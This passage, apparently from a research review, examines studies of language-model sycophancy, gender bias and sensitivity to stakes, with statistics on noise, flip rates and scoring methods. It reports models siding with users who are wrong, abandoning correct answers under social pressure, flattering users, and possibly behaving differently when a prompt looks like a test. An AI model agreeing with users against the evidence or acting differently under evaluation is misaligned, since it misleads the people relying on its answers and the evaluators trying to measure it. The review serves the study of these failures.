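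Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, had four models settle bets. They took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection designed to attract common misconceptions. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. For the number of ribs humans have, for example, the correct answer is 24 and the wrong one is 12. They told each model that the user and a friend had a bet, gave it both answers and asked who had won. The model had to reply "You" or "Friend".

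Each question came in four versions, with the user right or wrong and the user's answer first or last. The researchers ran each version 50 times, which gave 20,000 verdicts per model. Since the user is right in half the versions, a model that favours neither person should side with the user 50% of the time, even if it makes mistakes, as long as they help the user and the friend equally often. The table shows how often each model sided with the user. The last row averages the four published rows.

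| Version of the bet | Correct verdicts | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Mistral Large | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User right, user's answer first | 100% | 81.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| User right, user's answer last | 100% | 83.9% | 89.0% | 85.2% | 99.0% |
| User wrong, user's answer first | 0% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 17.9% | 12.5% |
| User wrong, user's answer last | 0% | 4.8% | 7.0% | 24.5% | 23.9% |
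| Average | 50% | 43.1% | 45.3% | 53.0% | 56.1% |

GPT-4o and Gemini favoured the user, while Claude and Mistral favoured the friend, which Ben Natan and Tsur call anti-sycophancy. The averages depend on the difference between two kinds of mistake:

share for the user = 50% + (undeserved wins − undeserved losses) / 2

An undeserved win is a bet the model awards to a user who is wrong, and an undeserved loss is a bet it denies to a user who is right. Claude gave the user undeserved wins in 3.4% of the bets the user should have lost and undeserved losses in 17.2% of the bets the user should have won, so the user won 43.1% on average. GPT-4o's figures were 21.2% and 15.2%, for an average of 53.0%. A model that made no mistakes would average 50%. GPT-4o came close to that despite making many mistakes, because most of its undeserved wins and losses cancelled out.

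### The preference for the last answer

All four models sided with the user more often when the user's answer came last. If *u* is the preference for the user and *o* is the preference for the last answer, a model sides with the user 50% + *u* + *o* of the time when the user's answer comes last and 50% + *u* − *o* when it comes first. So *o* is half the difference between the two shares, and *u* is their average minus 50%.

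| Model | Sided with the user: answer first | Sided with the user: answer last | Preference for the user, in points | Preference for the last answer, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41.8% | 44.4% | −6.9 | 1.3 |
| Mistral Large | 42.5% | 48.0% | −4.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | 54.9% | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 50.8% | 61.5% | 6.1 | 5.4 |

Gemini would have looked almost impartial if the researchers had always put the user's answer first, and almost twice as sycophantic as it was on average if they had always put it last.

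Ben Natan and Tsur say that the two preferences interact in a kind of "constructive interference", but the figures in the table can't show that one preference strengthens the other. Simply adding two preferences of unknown size can always fit two averages.

Order also affected two of the models when the user had no stake in the bet. When two of the user's friends bet against each other, Gemini significantly favoured the friend whose answer came second, by 6.95%, and so did Mistral, by 3.11%. Claude and GPT-4o showed no significant preference.

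### When nobody else loses

Ben Natan and Tsur then removed the bet and had the user report only one answer. In one version, a friend had asked the user a question, and the user reported their own answer and asked "Am I right?" In another, the user had asked the friend the question, reported the friend's answer and asked "Is my friend right?" The reported answer was correct half the time in both. A model that favours the user would say yes more often to "Am I right?" than to "Is my friend right?"

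Three of the four models did so significantly. The fourth leaned the same way, but within the margin of error. The published text lists Claude both among the three and as the exception, so one of those mentions should presumably be Mistral. Either way, neither of the two models that had favoured the friend in the bets clearly favoured the friend here.

Ben Natan and Tsur call this contrast "moral remorse", though they don't claim that models have intentions. In their reading, Claude and Mistral are sycophantic when it harms nobody, but overcompensate when the user's win would be someone else's loss. They speculate that the models learned this tendency during preference training, from human raters' ideas of fairness.

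This explanation has a problem even as a description of behaviour, because wrongly losing a bet harms the user as much as it harms the friend. If training had taught the models to avoid harming people, it should have made their verdicts more accurate rather than shifting the mistakes onto the user. The explanation would fit the results only if the models gave more weight to harming the friend than to harming the user.

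There are also simpler explanations, because the bet wasn't the only thing that changed. The possible replies changed from "You" and "Friend" to "Yes" and "No". A model slightly more likely to produce the word "Friend" would seem to be protecting the friend, and "You" might be confusing because it could refer to the model. The bets also showed the correct answer next to the wrong one, while the later questions showed only one answer, which a model could accept without comparing it to another. People also tend to ask "Is my friend right?" when they doubt the friend, which could make a model answer "No" more often.

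Replacing the bet with a simple disagreement would separate these explanations. The prompt could read "My friend and I disagree" and keep both answers and the same two replies. If Claude and Mistral still favoured the friend, the friend's loss couldn't be the reason. The prompts also don't include the amount of the bet. If the loss matters, the models should favour the friend more for a $1,000 bet than for a $1 bet. Without these comparisons, the experiment shows how models judge a bet, but not whether the money makes a difference.

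### How reliable the differences are

The 20,000 verdicts per model make the results look more precise than they are. Ben Natan and Tsur turned off random sampling, so the 50 repeats of each question add little information, but their significance test counts every repeat as independent.

Suppose the repeats added nothing, so each model gave only 400 independent verdicts. Based on the percentages in the four rows, the standard error of the average would be about 1.5 points for Claude, Mistral and Gemini, and 1.9 points for GPT-4o. The first three would still be at least three standard errors away from 50%. GPT-4o would be only 1.6 away, so its preference for the user could be due to chance. This calculation is rough, because it treats the four versions of a question as independent, and some of Claude's repeats did differ. (If they had all been the same, its percentages for 100 questions would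 be whole numbers.)

It is also unclear which Gemini model produced the results. The abstract and conclusion name Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the description of the experiment names Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model. All four models are now old, and their results differed, which is a reason not to assume that current models favour either side.

### Raising the stakes in economic games

Unlike these bets, most economic experiments specify the amounts. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger amounts make models choose less consistently. In each of 25 rounds, a model divided 100 points between two assets with different returns and was told that only one would pay out. In a second task, it divided the points between itself and another player. The prompt said that one randomly chosen round would determine the payoff.

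The researchers scored the consistency of the choices from 0 to 1. A person contradicts himself if he picks bundle A when he can afford bundle B, and later picks B when A is cheaper. A score of 1 means the choices contain no such contradictions.

Multiplying the payoffs by 10, 100 or 1,000 had no substantial effect on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.1 8B. But it made Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, less consistent:

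| Payoffs | Qwen's score when investing | Qwen's score when sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| 10 times larger | 0.932 | 0.991 |
| 100 times larger | 0.899 | 0.968 |
| 1,000 times larger | 0.802 | 0.935 |

In comparable investment tasks, groups of people average between 0.881 and 0.980, so Qwen fell from the top of the human range to below it. Wang and colleagues call the fall surprising and don't explain it. Perhaps a small model handles long numbers less well. Higher stakes alone wouldn't make choices contradict each other, though they might change what a person chooses.

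Removing the payment rule had no substantial effect on any model. GPT-4o's investment score, for example, fell by 0.004. The researchers also changed the instruction from maximising the payoff to choosing the solutions "that you like most", so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payment.

The score measures only consistency, so these results don't rule out other effects of stakes. A model could become much more cautious with larger sums and still score 1, as long as it was equally cautious in every round.

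Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested eight models in the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum with another player, who has no say. Human players give away about 28% on average, and a smaller share as the sum grows. The researchers used ten neutral wordings of the instructions and varied the amount and the unit.

Most models usually split the sum equally, and DeepSeek and Claude almost always did, whatever the sum. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away a larger share of larger sums, whereas people give away a smaller share. It was also far more generous when the prompt said "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin", which is the same currency, so its choices don't depend only on what the money is worth.

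### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Larger stakes can be a good reason to choose differently, so a changed choice isn't necessarily an error. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which, according to standard theory, the size of the stakes should make no difference. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma as suspects under interrogation, each wanting the smallest possible penalty. The penalties weren't money, but the same theory would apply to dollars.

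If both players cooperate, each gets a penalty of 2. If both defect, each gets 6. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets 10. In a single round, defecting reduces a player's penalty by 2 if the partner cooperates and by 4 if the partner defects. Multiplying every penalty by a positive number *λ*, like converting dollars to cents, changes these reductions to 2*λ* and 4*λ*. Defecting is still better for the individual, and mutual cooperation is still better for the pair.

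The researchers tested five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20) in five languages, using ten values of *λ* from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation rates changed substantially with *λ*, but often in opposite directions for different models, so the average across the five doesn't describe any of them.

The scale also changed how the models followed instructions about their role. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five cooperated more often after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative". At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more often after "You are cooperative". The models are probably responding to how the numbers look in the prompt, as they do to other details of wording. A fixed desire for a good outcome seems unlikely to produce this pattern.

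Han and colleagues point out that the theory predicts no change only if the penalties are all that matters to the player. The story about the interrogation stays the same when the penalties shrink, and a person might reasonably think a penalty of 0.02 is too small to betray a partner over. Results are also hard to compare between languages, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts called the payoffs penalties but told the players to maximise a reward.

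### Why a model playing a paid participant is not taking a bribe

A bribe works by giving the recipient something he wants, but nobody pays a model for playing these games. Wang and colleagues began their prompt with "I want you to act as a human decision maker". They recommend keeping the payment rules in the prompt so that the results can be compared with those of human experiments.

When a model plays the game for $1,000, it either describes what a person in that position might do or works out which option pays the most. If its answer changes with the sum, it may be imitating how people react to larger sums. Gemini's growing generosity would be a poor imitation, but whether a model shares or keeps the money doesn't show that it is kind or greedy.

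These findings are consistent with promised payments failing to improve a model's work. They could still matter if a model negotiates or invests for a user, because the money is then real and belongs to someone else. The model's choices shouldn't depend on whether the prompt gives prices in dollars or cents.

### Advice from someone who is paid to give it

When the source of a claim gets the money, as with the doctor's fee, an answer that expresses more doubt about the claim is adaptation. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the ability to take a source's motives into account "motivational vigilance".

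The first experiment was a guessing game. Two players each estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a picture, and the second player had a harder picture with the same answer. The second player then either received advice from the first player or "spied" on the first player's guess. As the second player, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards the spied guess than towards the advice, as people do. Both models also moved further when the players shared their winnings than when they competed.

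The game made vigilance easy, because the instructions said that advice didn't have to be honest and that spying always revealed the real guess. When the models reasoned step by step, they also moved much further toward the other player's number than people did. They moved more than 60% of the way in three of four cases, while people moved 34% for advice and 37% for spied guesses.

A second experiment varied who gave the advice and how much they earned from it. In one scenario, a romantic partner, a close friend, a neighbour or a stranger recommended a credit card and earned a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. The model rated the quality of the offer from 0 to 100 for each of the 16 combinations. The other two scenarios involved a doctor whom a drug company had paid up to $10,000 and an estate agent with a commission of up to 20%.

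### How much a rational listener should discount the advice

Wu and colleagues compared the ratings with a mathematical model of a rational listener, developed by Oktar and colleagues. It assumes that the speaker wants a mixture of what is good for the listener and what is good for himself:

joint reward = *λ* × listener's reward + (1 − *λ*) × speaker's reward

In this formula, *λ* measures the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. (It is unrelated to the payoff scale in the prisoner's dilemma.) The speaker is more likely to recommend something when that would increase the joint reward. The listener then works backwards from the recommendation, considering how likely the speaker would have been to recommend the card if it were good and if it were bad.

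A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a card is equally likely to be good, worth +1 to the listener, or bad, worth −1. The speaker either recommends it or says nothing, and the listener follows any recommendation. The probability of a recommendation is

P(recommend) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × joint reward)).

A stranger with a *λ* of 0.2 and no bonus recommends a good card with a probability of 60% and a bad one with a probability of 40%. If he recommends a card, the listener should think the probability that it is good is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40), or 60%. A bonus worth +1 to the stranger raises his probability of recommending a good card to 88% and a bad one to 77%. Since he would now probably recommend the card either way, his recommendation is only weak evidence that the card is good.

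| Speaker | Probability that the card is good: no bonus | With a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger (*λ* = 0.2) | 60% | 53% |
| Partner (*λ* = 0.8) | 83% | 79% |

The same bonus should therefore reduce trust in the stranger's advice more than trust in the partner's.

Wu and colleagues had each language model rate how much each speaker cared about the listener and how much each bonus would matter to that speaker. They put these ratings into the formula and measured the correlation between its predictions and the model's ratings of the offers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in perfect proportion.

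| Model | Correlation with the rational listener | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The large models without built-in reasoning did best. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was low on average, but it was 0.79 when the prompt put the model itself in the buyer's position and −0.14 when the model was advising a user. The reasoning models may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers limited their output to 750 tokens and ran them only 10 times per condition, compared with 40 for most others.

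A high correlation doesn't show that a model discounts paid advice enough. If a model always lowered its rating by a tenth as much as the rational listener did, say by 2 points instead of 20, the correlation would still be 1. The set-up also drew attention to the money, because the prompt gave the exact bonus and the model rated all 16 combinations in one conversation where little else changed.

### Sponsored videos

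Real advertisements contain much more than a name and a sum. Wu and colleagues collected 300 sponsored messages from YouTube videos, removed the brand names and asked three of the large models about the quality of each product. In separate conversations, the models rated how trustworthy the channel was and how much the sponsorship was worth to it. The correlation between the models' judgments of quality and those of the rational listener fell to between −0.01 and 0.19, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt.

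This fall could have occurred even if the models discounted the advertisements for being paid. Every message was paid and the prompts didn't give the amount, so the incentives probably varied less than they did between bonuses of $0 and $1,000. An incentive that varies less can explain less of the variation in the ratings. The messages also described the products. A model that judges a product by its features is using information that the rational listener lacks, so its ratings will fit the formula less well even if it discounts paid messages properly. The researchers could have measured the discount directly by presenting the same message both as a paid sponsorship and as the presenter's unpaid opinion.

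Long messages may also have distracted the models from the motive. In ten of twelve comparisons, the ratings correlated more strongly with the rational listener's for the shortest quarter of the messages than for the longest. In the other two, both correlations were zero to about 15 decimal places, which suggests that one set of scores didn't vary.

The correlation rose in all twelve combinations of model and prompt, significantly in eight, when the prompt included an added sentence instructing the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to its intentions and incentives. The highest correlation was 0.31, for GPT-4o, still far below its 0.91 in the simple scenarios. So the models could take the seller's motive into account more than they did by default. A user who asks about a product could try adding a similar sentence, though the experiment measured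 only how well the ratings fitted the formula, not whether the advice improved.

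## How to tell appropriate adaptation from bias and sycophancy

When an answer changes after a user mentions her gender or offers money, the change could be adaptation, stereotyping, sycophancy or chance. An evaluator can separate these by asking three questions in order:

1. Does the answer change more often, or more consistently in one direction, than it does when nothing relevant changes?
2. Does the added fact change the right answer?
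3. If it doesn't, does the answer move towards what the user believes or wants, or towards what people associate with the user's group?

The order matters because a change that chance could have produced needs no further explanation, and a justified change is neither stereotyping nor sycophancy. A change that exceeds the noise but fits neither description in the third question is best called sensitivity to wording. Asking the model can't replace these questions, because models often deny that gender affected an answer when it did.

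| Case | Does the added fact change the right answer? | Justified change | Fault to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman asks how much iron she needs | Usually, since women who menstruate need more iron than men | A higher figure | The same figure for everybody (a failure to adapt), or a simpler explanation for women (stereotyping) |
| A woman asks what salary to request | No, if the job and qualifications are the same | None in the figure | A lower figure (stereotyping) |
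| A user states a wrong belief | Hardly, if the evidence is clear | An explanation of the mistake | Agreement with the belief (sycophancy) |
| A user promises a tip for a correct answer | No | Perhaps more care | A different answer (sensitivity to wording) |
| A paid adviser recommends a product | Yes, because the payment makes the recommendation weaker evidence | More doubt about the recommendation | As much trust as in unpaid advice (a failure to adapt) |

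In the iron example, gender is only a proxy for menstruation, which raises the requirement. A woman of 70 doesn't need the higher figure, so a good answer would mention age. A reply can also contain both a justified change and a fault, such as the right figure with a needlessly simplified explanation. The evaluator has to judge the two separately.

### How often answers change by chance

Suppose a model chooses option A 90% of the time, whichever gender the prompt states. An experimenter runs the "woman" version once and the "man" version once. The chance that only the "woman" version gets A is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, and the chance that only the "man" version does is also 9%. The flip rate, or how often the two answers differ, is therefore 18%, even though gender has no effect.

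More generally, if the model chooses A with probability *p* for a woman and *q* for a man, then

flip rate = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

Running the "woman" version twice gives a noise floor of 2*p*(1 − *p*), and running the "man" version twice gives 2*q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the average of these two floors from the flip rate leaves

flip rate − average noise floor = (*p* − *q*)².

Because the difference is squared, a modest effect barely raises the flip rate. If a model chooses A 90% of the time for women and 80% for men, the flip rate is 26% and the average noise floor is 25%, so the 10-point difference adds only one point to the flip rate.

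Real noise floors can be just as high. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, submitted 1,000 Reddit conflict posts three times each to the chat websites of four models. GPT-4o then labeled whether each reply validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's framing. All three labels matched in 75.8% of cases. When three yes-or-no labels don't all match, two of the three pairs differ, so two single runs would differ in about 16% of all cases (24.2% × 2/3). The same calculation gives 8% for validation and 22% for softened criticism. If adding "I am a woman" to the prompt changed 16% of these labels, that would be no more than the change expected from repeating the prompt.

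### Direction and frequency

A directional test checks whether answers change more often in one direction than the other, since noise should change them about equally in both. Suppose an experimenter asks 1,000 questions once in each version, and 180 answers differ. If the differences are due only to chance, about 90 answers should change in each direction, give or take 7 (one standard deviation). A split of 110 to 70 is three standard deviations from even, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The flip rate alone would not reveal this, because it is still 18%, the same as noise alone would produce in the example above.

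In a directional test, effects in opposite directions can cancel out. A model might steer women towards nursing and away from engineering, and a test that counts how often it says "yes, apply" could find no difference. Experimenters can avoid this by counting shifts towards and away from the stereotype, as OpenAI did in its study of users' names.

In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) use a paired test for numerical answers such as salaries. They average the differences between the two answers in each pair, then randomly reverse the signs of the differences many times and recalculate the average each time. If the user's background has no effect, a difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the real average should look like the recalculated ones. They also tighten the threshold for significance when they compare several groups. Five gender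 configurations, for example, give ten possible comparisons, so a 5% threshold becomes 0.5% for each.

Differences between free-text replies have no obvious direction, so Jin and colleagues score how similar two replies are and test whether the typical score falls below a chosen threshold. The threshold should reflect how similar two replies to the same prompt usually are. Otherwise, ordinary variation would look like a response to the user's background.

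### How the wording of a test changes the measured bias

Repeating a prompt reveals only the noise from sampling, but a measured gender bias can also depend on how the experimenter words the task. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) tested six open models to see which pronouns the models associate with physical attributes, such as long hair or a moustache. They varied whether the prompt contained an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. In one task, the plainest version began "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear", and the gendered version replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun".

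The comparison uses the probabilities a model gives to "he", "she" and "they" under two wordings:

distance = ½ × (change in "he" + change in "she" + change in "they"),

where each change counts as positive. If "he" falls from 60% to 30%, "they" rises from 10% to 40% and "she" stays at 30%, the distance is 0.3, meaning that 30% of the probability has moved. A distance of 0 means the wording made no difference, and 1 is the maximum.

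For most models, the distance averaged about 0.5, but Llama 3.1 8B was much less sensitive. Prompts that looked more like a test of gender bias generally made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. When Gao and Kreiss made minimal changes to prompts from earlier studies, the measured bias often shifted or reversed.

They suggest that models may have a "testing mode", meaning a pattern of behaviour and not a separate internal state. But the experiment can't establish that the models respond to being tested, because asking for a gendered pronoun is a different request from asking for a word, and a model that follows instructions should answer the two differently. Either way, a bias found with one wording may not appear with another, so a study needs several wordings before it can describe a model as biased towards women or men in general.

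Gao and Kreiss found that counting the pronouns a model chose often exaggerated its bias compared with reading the probabilities it assigned to them. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 55% and "she" 45%. If it always picks the more likely word, it writes "he" every time, so counting makes a modest preference look like a complete one.

### When different treatment is right

Once a shift is clearly larger than the noise, the evaluator has to decide whether the right answer also changes. Many fairness tests skip this step. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 benchmarks and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. A model could get a perfect score on such a benchmark by ignoring group membership entirely, but it would then make mistakes when the right answer depends on the group. For example, Claude wrongly told the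 researchers that the military's fitness requirements were the same for men and women.

Their own test has 16,000 questions in eight sets. In each set, 1,000 questions call for distinguishing between two groups and 1,000 call for treating them alike. One legal question describes a shop that forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads, and asks which headpiece it may refuse to allow at an interview. The correct answer is a baseball cap and not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice. For the questions that call for a distinction, the score is

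difference awareness = correct answers / all answers.

Each question has three options, so guessing scores about one third on difference awareness. A model that always answers "no difference" scores 0, although it gets the half of the questions where that is the correct answer right. A second score, contextual awareness, is lower for models that distinguish between groups when they shouldn't. Wang and colleagues tested ten models and report that existing methods for reducing bias can make difference awareness worse.

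They also separate descriptive questions, which have factual answers (such as what the draft laws require), from normative ones, which depend on values (such as whether an employer should make a special effort to recruit one group). The benchmark's designers chose the values behind the "correct" answers to normative questions, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may prefer others. They therefore advise against averaging the eight sets into one score.

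Distinguishing descriptive questions from requests for advice is useful when the topic is salary, because the two are easy to confuse. The accurate answer to "What do women in this job earn?" may be less than men earn. If a model answered "What should I ask for?" with that figure, it would give women lower targets because women already earn less.

A model may also infer a relevant fact that the user never stated. Jin and colleagues use the term "implicit personalisation" for inferring a user's background from the way she writes and tailoring the answer to it. Their opening example is the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling of "color" suggests an American user, for whom a football is brown, while a British user would probably expect black and white.

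One proposal is to judge each case by its consequences, whether it breaks a law or regulation, and whether people would accept it if they knew about it. The proposal gives three examples. Adapting to British or American English generally helps the user. Giving users a worse education because they seem to come from a poorer background harms them. Telling believers in misinformation what they want to hear may satisfy them at the time but harms society. This last case is also sycophancy, although the model infers the user's belief instead of being told it.

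These tests can still conflict. A model that guesses a user's gender from a chat about make-up and raises its iron recommendation might help most such users, but some wouldn't want it to guess, and the guess will sometimes be wrong. The football question has a better solution, which is to mention both kinds of ball. Jin and colleagues describe this as the general answer. Similarly, a model can give the iron requirement for women who menstruate and for other adults, and let the user pick. This adds only a sentence and avoids guessing the user's gender.

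### Whether the answer follows the user's view

If the added fact doesn't justify the change, the evaluator can test for sycophancy by reversing the user's opinion. A sycophantic answer should reverse too. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turn this idea into a score that needs neither a correct answer nor another model as judge. They add a sentence that nudges the model towards a given answer, such as "yes", and then a matching sentence that nudges it away. The score is

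S = log₁₀ [(P(yes after a nudge towards yes) + τ) / (P(yes after a nudge away from yes) + τ)].

The constant τ, set at one millionth, prevents division by zero. If the model answers "yes" 80% of the time after the first nudge and 40% after the second, the ratio is 2 and S is 0.30. A score of 0 means the nudges made no difference, and a negative score means the model's answers shifted in the opposite direction to the user's nudges.

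The researchers tested six models on 500 items from each of three collections. On Reddit conflicts, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. On contested yes-or-no questions, Gemma 3 4B scored 0.66 and Llama 4 Scout 0.64, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly below zero. Scores were higher still when the models had to choose the better of two written answers. On that task, Mistral averaged 1.35 and reached 5.97 when the nudge was a confident command.

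That last figure mostly reflects the constant τ. With τ at one millionth, S can't exceed about 6, and it approaches 6 only when the second probability is essentially zero. If Mistral chose the first answer 93% of the time after one nudge and never after the other, S would be 5.97. With τ at 0.01, the same behaviour would score 1.97. The behaviour is highly sycophantic in either case, but a few values as large as 5.97 can dominate an average.

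The score also depends on which answer the researchers count. In the example above, "yes" answers fell from 80% to 40%, for a score of 0.30. Counting the "no" answers, which rose from 20% to 60%, gives 0.48. A drop from 2% to 1% would also score 0.30, although it affects only one answer in a hundred. Readers therefore need the two percentages as well as the score.

Bhalla and Gligorić found that a simple instruction not to be sycophantic was unreliable and made some models worse. A longer prompt with ten worked examples worked better. It led the model to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. On the contested questions, the longer prompt reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02 when the user sounded certain. A model that answers "yes" to everything also scores 0, so a low score doesn't prove good judgment.

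### Questions, statements and social pressure

The way a user phrases a message affects sycophancy even when the topic stays the same. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared questions with statements of the same claim. The prompts covered hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and varied in how certain the user sounded and whether the wording was "I believe" or "the user believes". Two language models graded the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

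Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Part of that gap is unavoidable because a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with. The comparisons between statements are more informative, and they show that sycophancy was higher for beliefs than for plain statements, and higher still for convictions. It was also higher with "I believe" than with "the user believes". The choice of grader affected the scores a lot, and much more than the topic did, so the size of these differences is less certain than their direction.

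Rewriting the user's statement as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic did. The reduction was largest when a separate model rewrote the statement, so that the answering model saw only the question.

In experiments on gender, the two versions of a prompt must match in form. If the user asks "Could it be B?" in the "woman" version but says "It's B" in the "man" version, the phrasing alone could cause a difference in sycophancy.

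*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) measured how much a model's sycophancy changes when the situation stays the same but the social pressure varies. Nine open models received eight versions of each prompt. One version was neutral. In five others, the user was confident, hesitant or upset, wanted reassurance, or said that others agreed. Another invited a different view of the situation, and the last told the model to judge independently. Each reply counted as either sycophantic or not.

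Their sensitivity score is the share of pairs of versions that received different labels. If *k* of the eight replies are sycophantic, the score for that situation is

*k*(8 − *k*) / 28.

The score is 0 if all eight replies have the same label and reaches its maximum of 0.57 if they split evenly. A model that is always sycophantic therefore scores 0, the same as one that never is, so Huang and colleagues separately report the rate of sycophancy under the neutral prompt.

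The sensitivity score also includes noise. A model that gives a sycophantic reply 90% of the time, whatever the prompt, would average 0.18, the same as the flip rate calculated earlier. And the score rises when a model improves, for example if it stops flattering the user only when instructed to judge independently. The direction of the changes is therefore more informative. Random variation wouldn't explain why requests for reassurance and expressions of distress often increased sycophancy, while the invitation to take a different view and the instruction to judge independently tended to reduce it.

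A model can change its answer without being sycophantic. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas with answers on a scale from 1 to 7, then presented an argument for a different position. When the new position was at most two points away, models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards it on average. When it was at least four points away, they moved only 7% to 24%. If the models were changing their answers just to agree, the distance shouldn't matter so much.

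In another experiment, Wang and Koch attributed the same position to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. Models were generally more influenced by positions presented as their own earlier answers. Sycophancy toward the user can't explain such a shift, just as it can't explain the influence of outside sources in Shapira and colleagues' experiment. But the dilemmas have no correct answers, so we can't tell from the experiments which changes were justified.

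### Disputes about what the tests measure

Researchers disagree about whether automated tests can establish sycophancy. Batzner and colleagues argue that the word describes behaviour aimed at human approval, but none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the supposedly sycophantic answers. They recommend terms such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" until researchers measure this.

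Researchers have since begun to collect those judgments. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies to personal and workplace conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Their ratings of sycophancy rose with the intended level, most sharply between replies meant to be supportive and those meant to be sycophantic. People can therefore recognise the difference when researchers build it into the replies, but the differences in ordinary replies may be subtler.

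Whether a test needs human ratings depends on the kind of sycophancy it measures. Ratings are most useful for judging tone and flattery. They are less useful for detecting whether a model changes its answer for different users, because someone reading one reply can't know what the model would have told another user. Raters may also mistake agreement with their own views for good judgment. Li and colleagues place sycophancy at the boundary between getting along with the user and keeping to the evidence, and an evaluator can check a reply against the evidence without asking people whether they felt flattered.

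Experts also disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Almost all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

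The average of all 106 ratings had a reliability of 0.960, which might seem to contradict this. It follows from the number of raters, because individual differences cancel out in a large average:

106 × 0.184 / (1 + 105 × 0.184) = 0.960.

The group's ranking of the behaviours is therefore stable, although any two experts may disagree considerably. If only one or two researchers decide what counts as sycophantic, a study's results could depend on who they are.

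The experts rated abandoning a correct answer when the user objects as the most sycophantic behaviour. They also recognised open flattery as sycophantic, but their ratings for subtler behaviour towards the user as a person averaged only 0.14, close to neutral. This category includes using simpler language for users who seem less educated, and most of the differences in style between replies to women and men.

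Tests that measure different behaviours can rank the same models in opposite orders. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which tests whether models give up factual answers under pressure, but as the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tests validation and advice. Both results may be correct, but neither shows whether Gemini is sycophantic in general.

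Another dispute concerns how researchers access the models. Most use an API, which lets a program send prompts directly to the model, while most people use a chat website or app, where the company may add its own instructions and other features. Klem and Peters report that a 2026 review by Peters and Piedrahita, *How valid are existing measures of AI sycophancy?*, found that 96% of 113 studies relied mainly on APIs and that few checked whether answers were stable.

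Klem and Peters used the same prompts to compare the two. The table shows how often the replies were socially sycophantic, based on the three behaviours described earlier and a test of whether the model tells both sides of the same conflict that they are not at fault.

| Model | API | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
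| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

API tests may therefore understate what users of the first three models encounter. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, mainly because it found neither side of a conflict at fault in 82.3% of cases through the API but only 43.0% on the website. Klem and Peters suggest that a cultural emphasis on social harmony may have contributed. That alone wouldn't explain why the same company's model gave such different results through the API and the website. The study can't show which feature of the websites made the difference, and some of the softer replies may have been appropriately tactful.

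### A minimal study of gender, opinion and reward

To find out whether gender, opinion and reward affect one another, an experimenter has to vary all three in the same study. The smallest useful version gives each one two settings:

- **Gender:** "I am a woman" or "I am a man"
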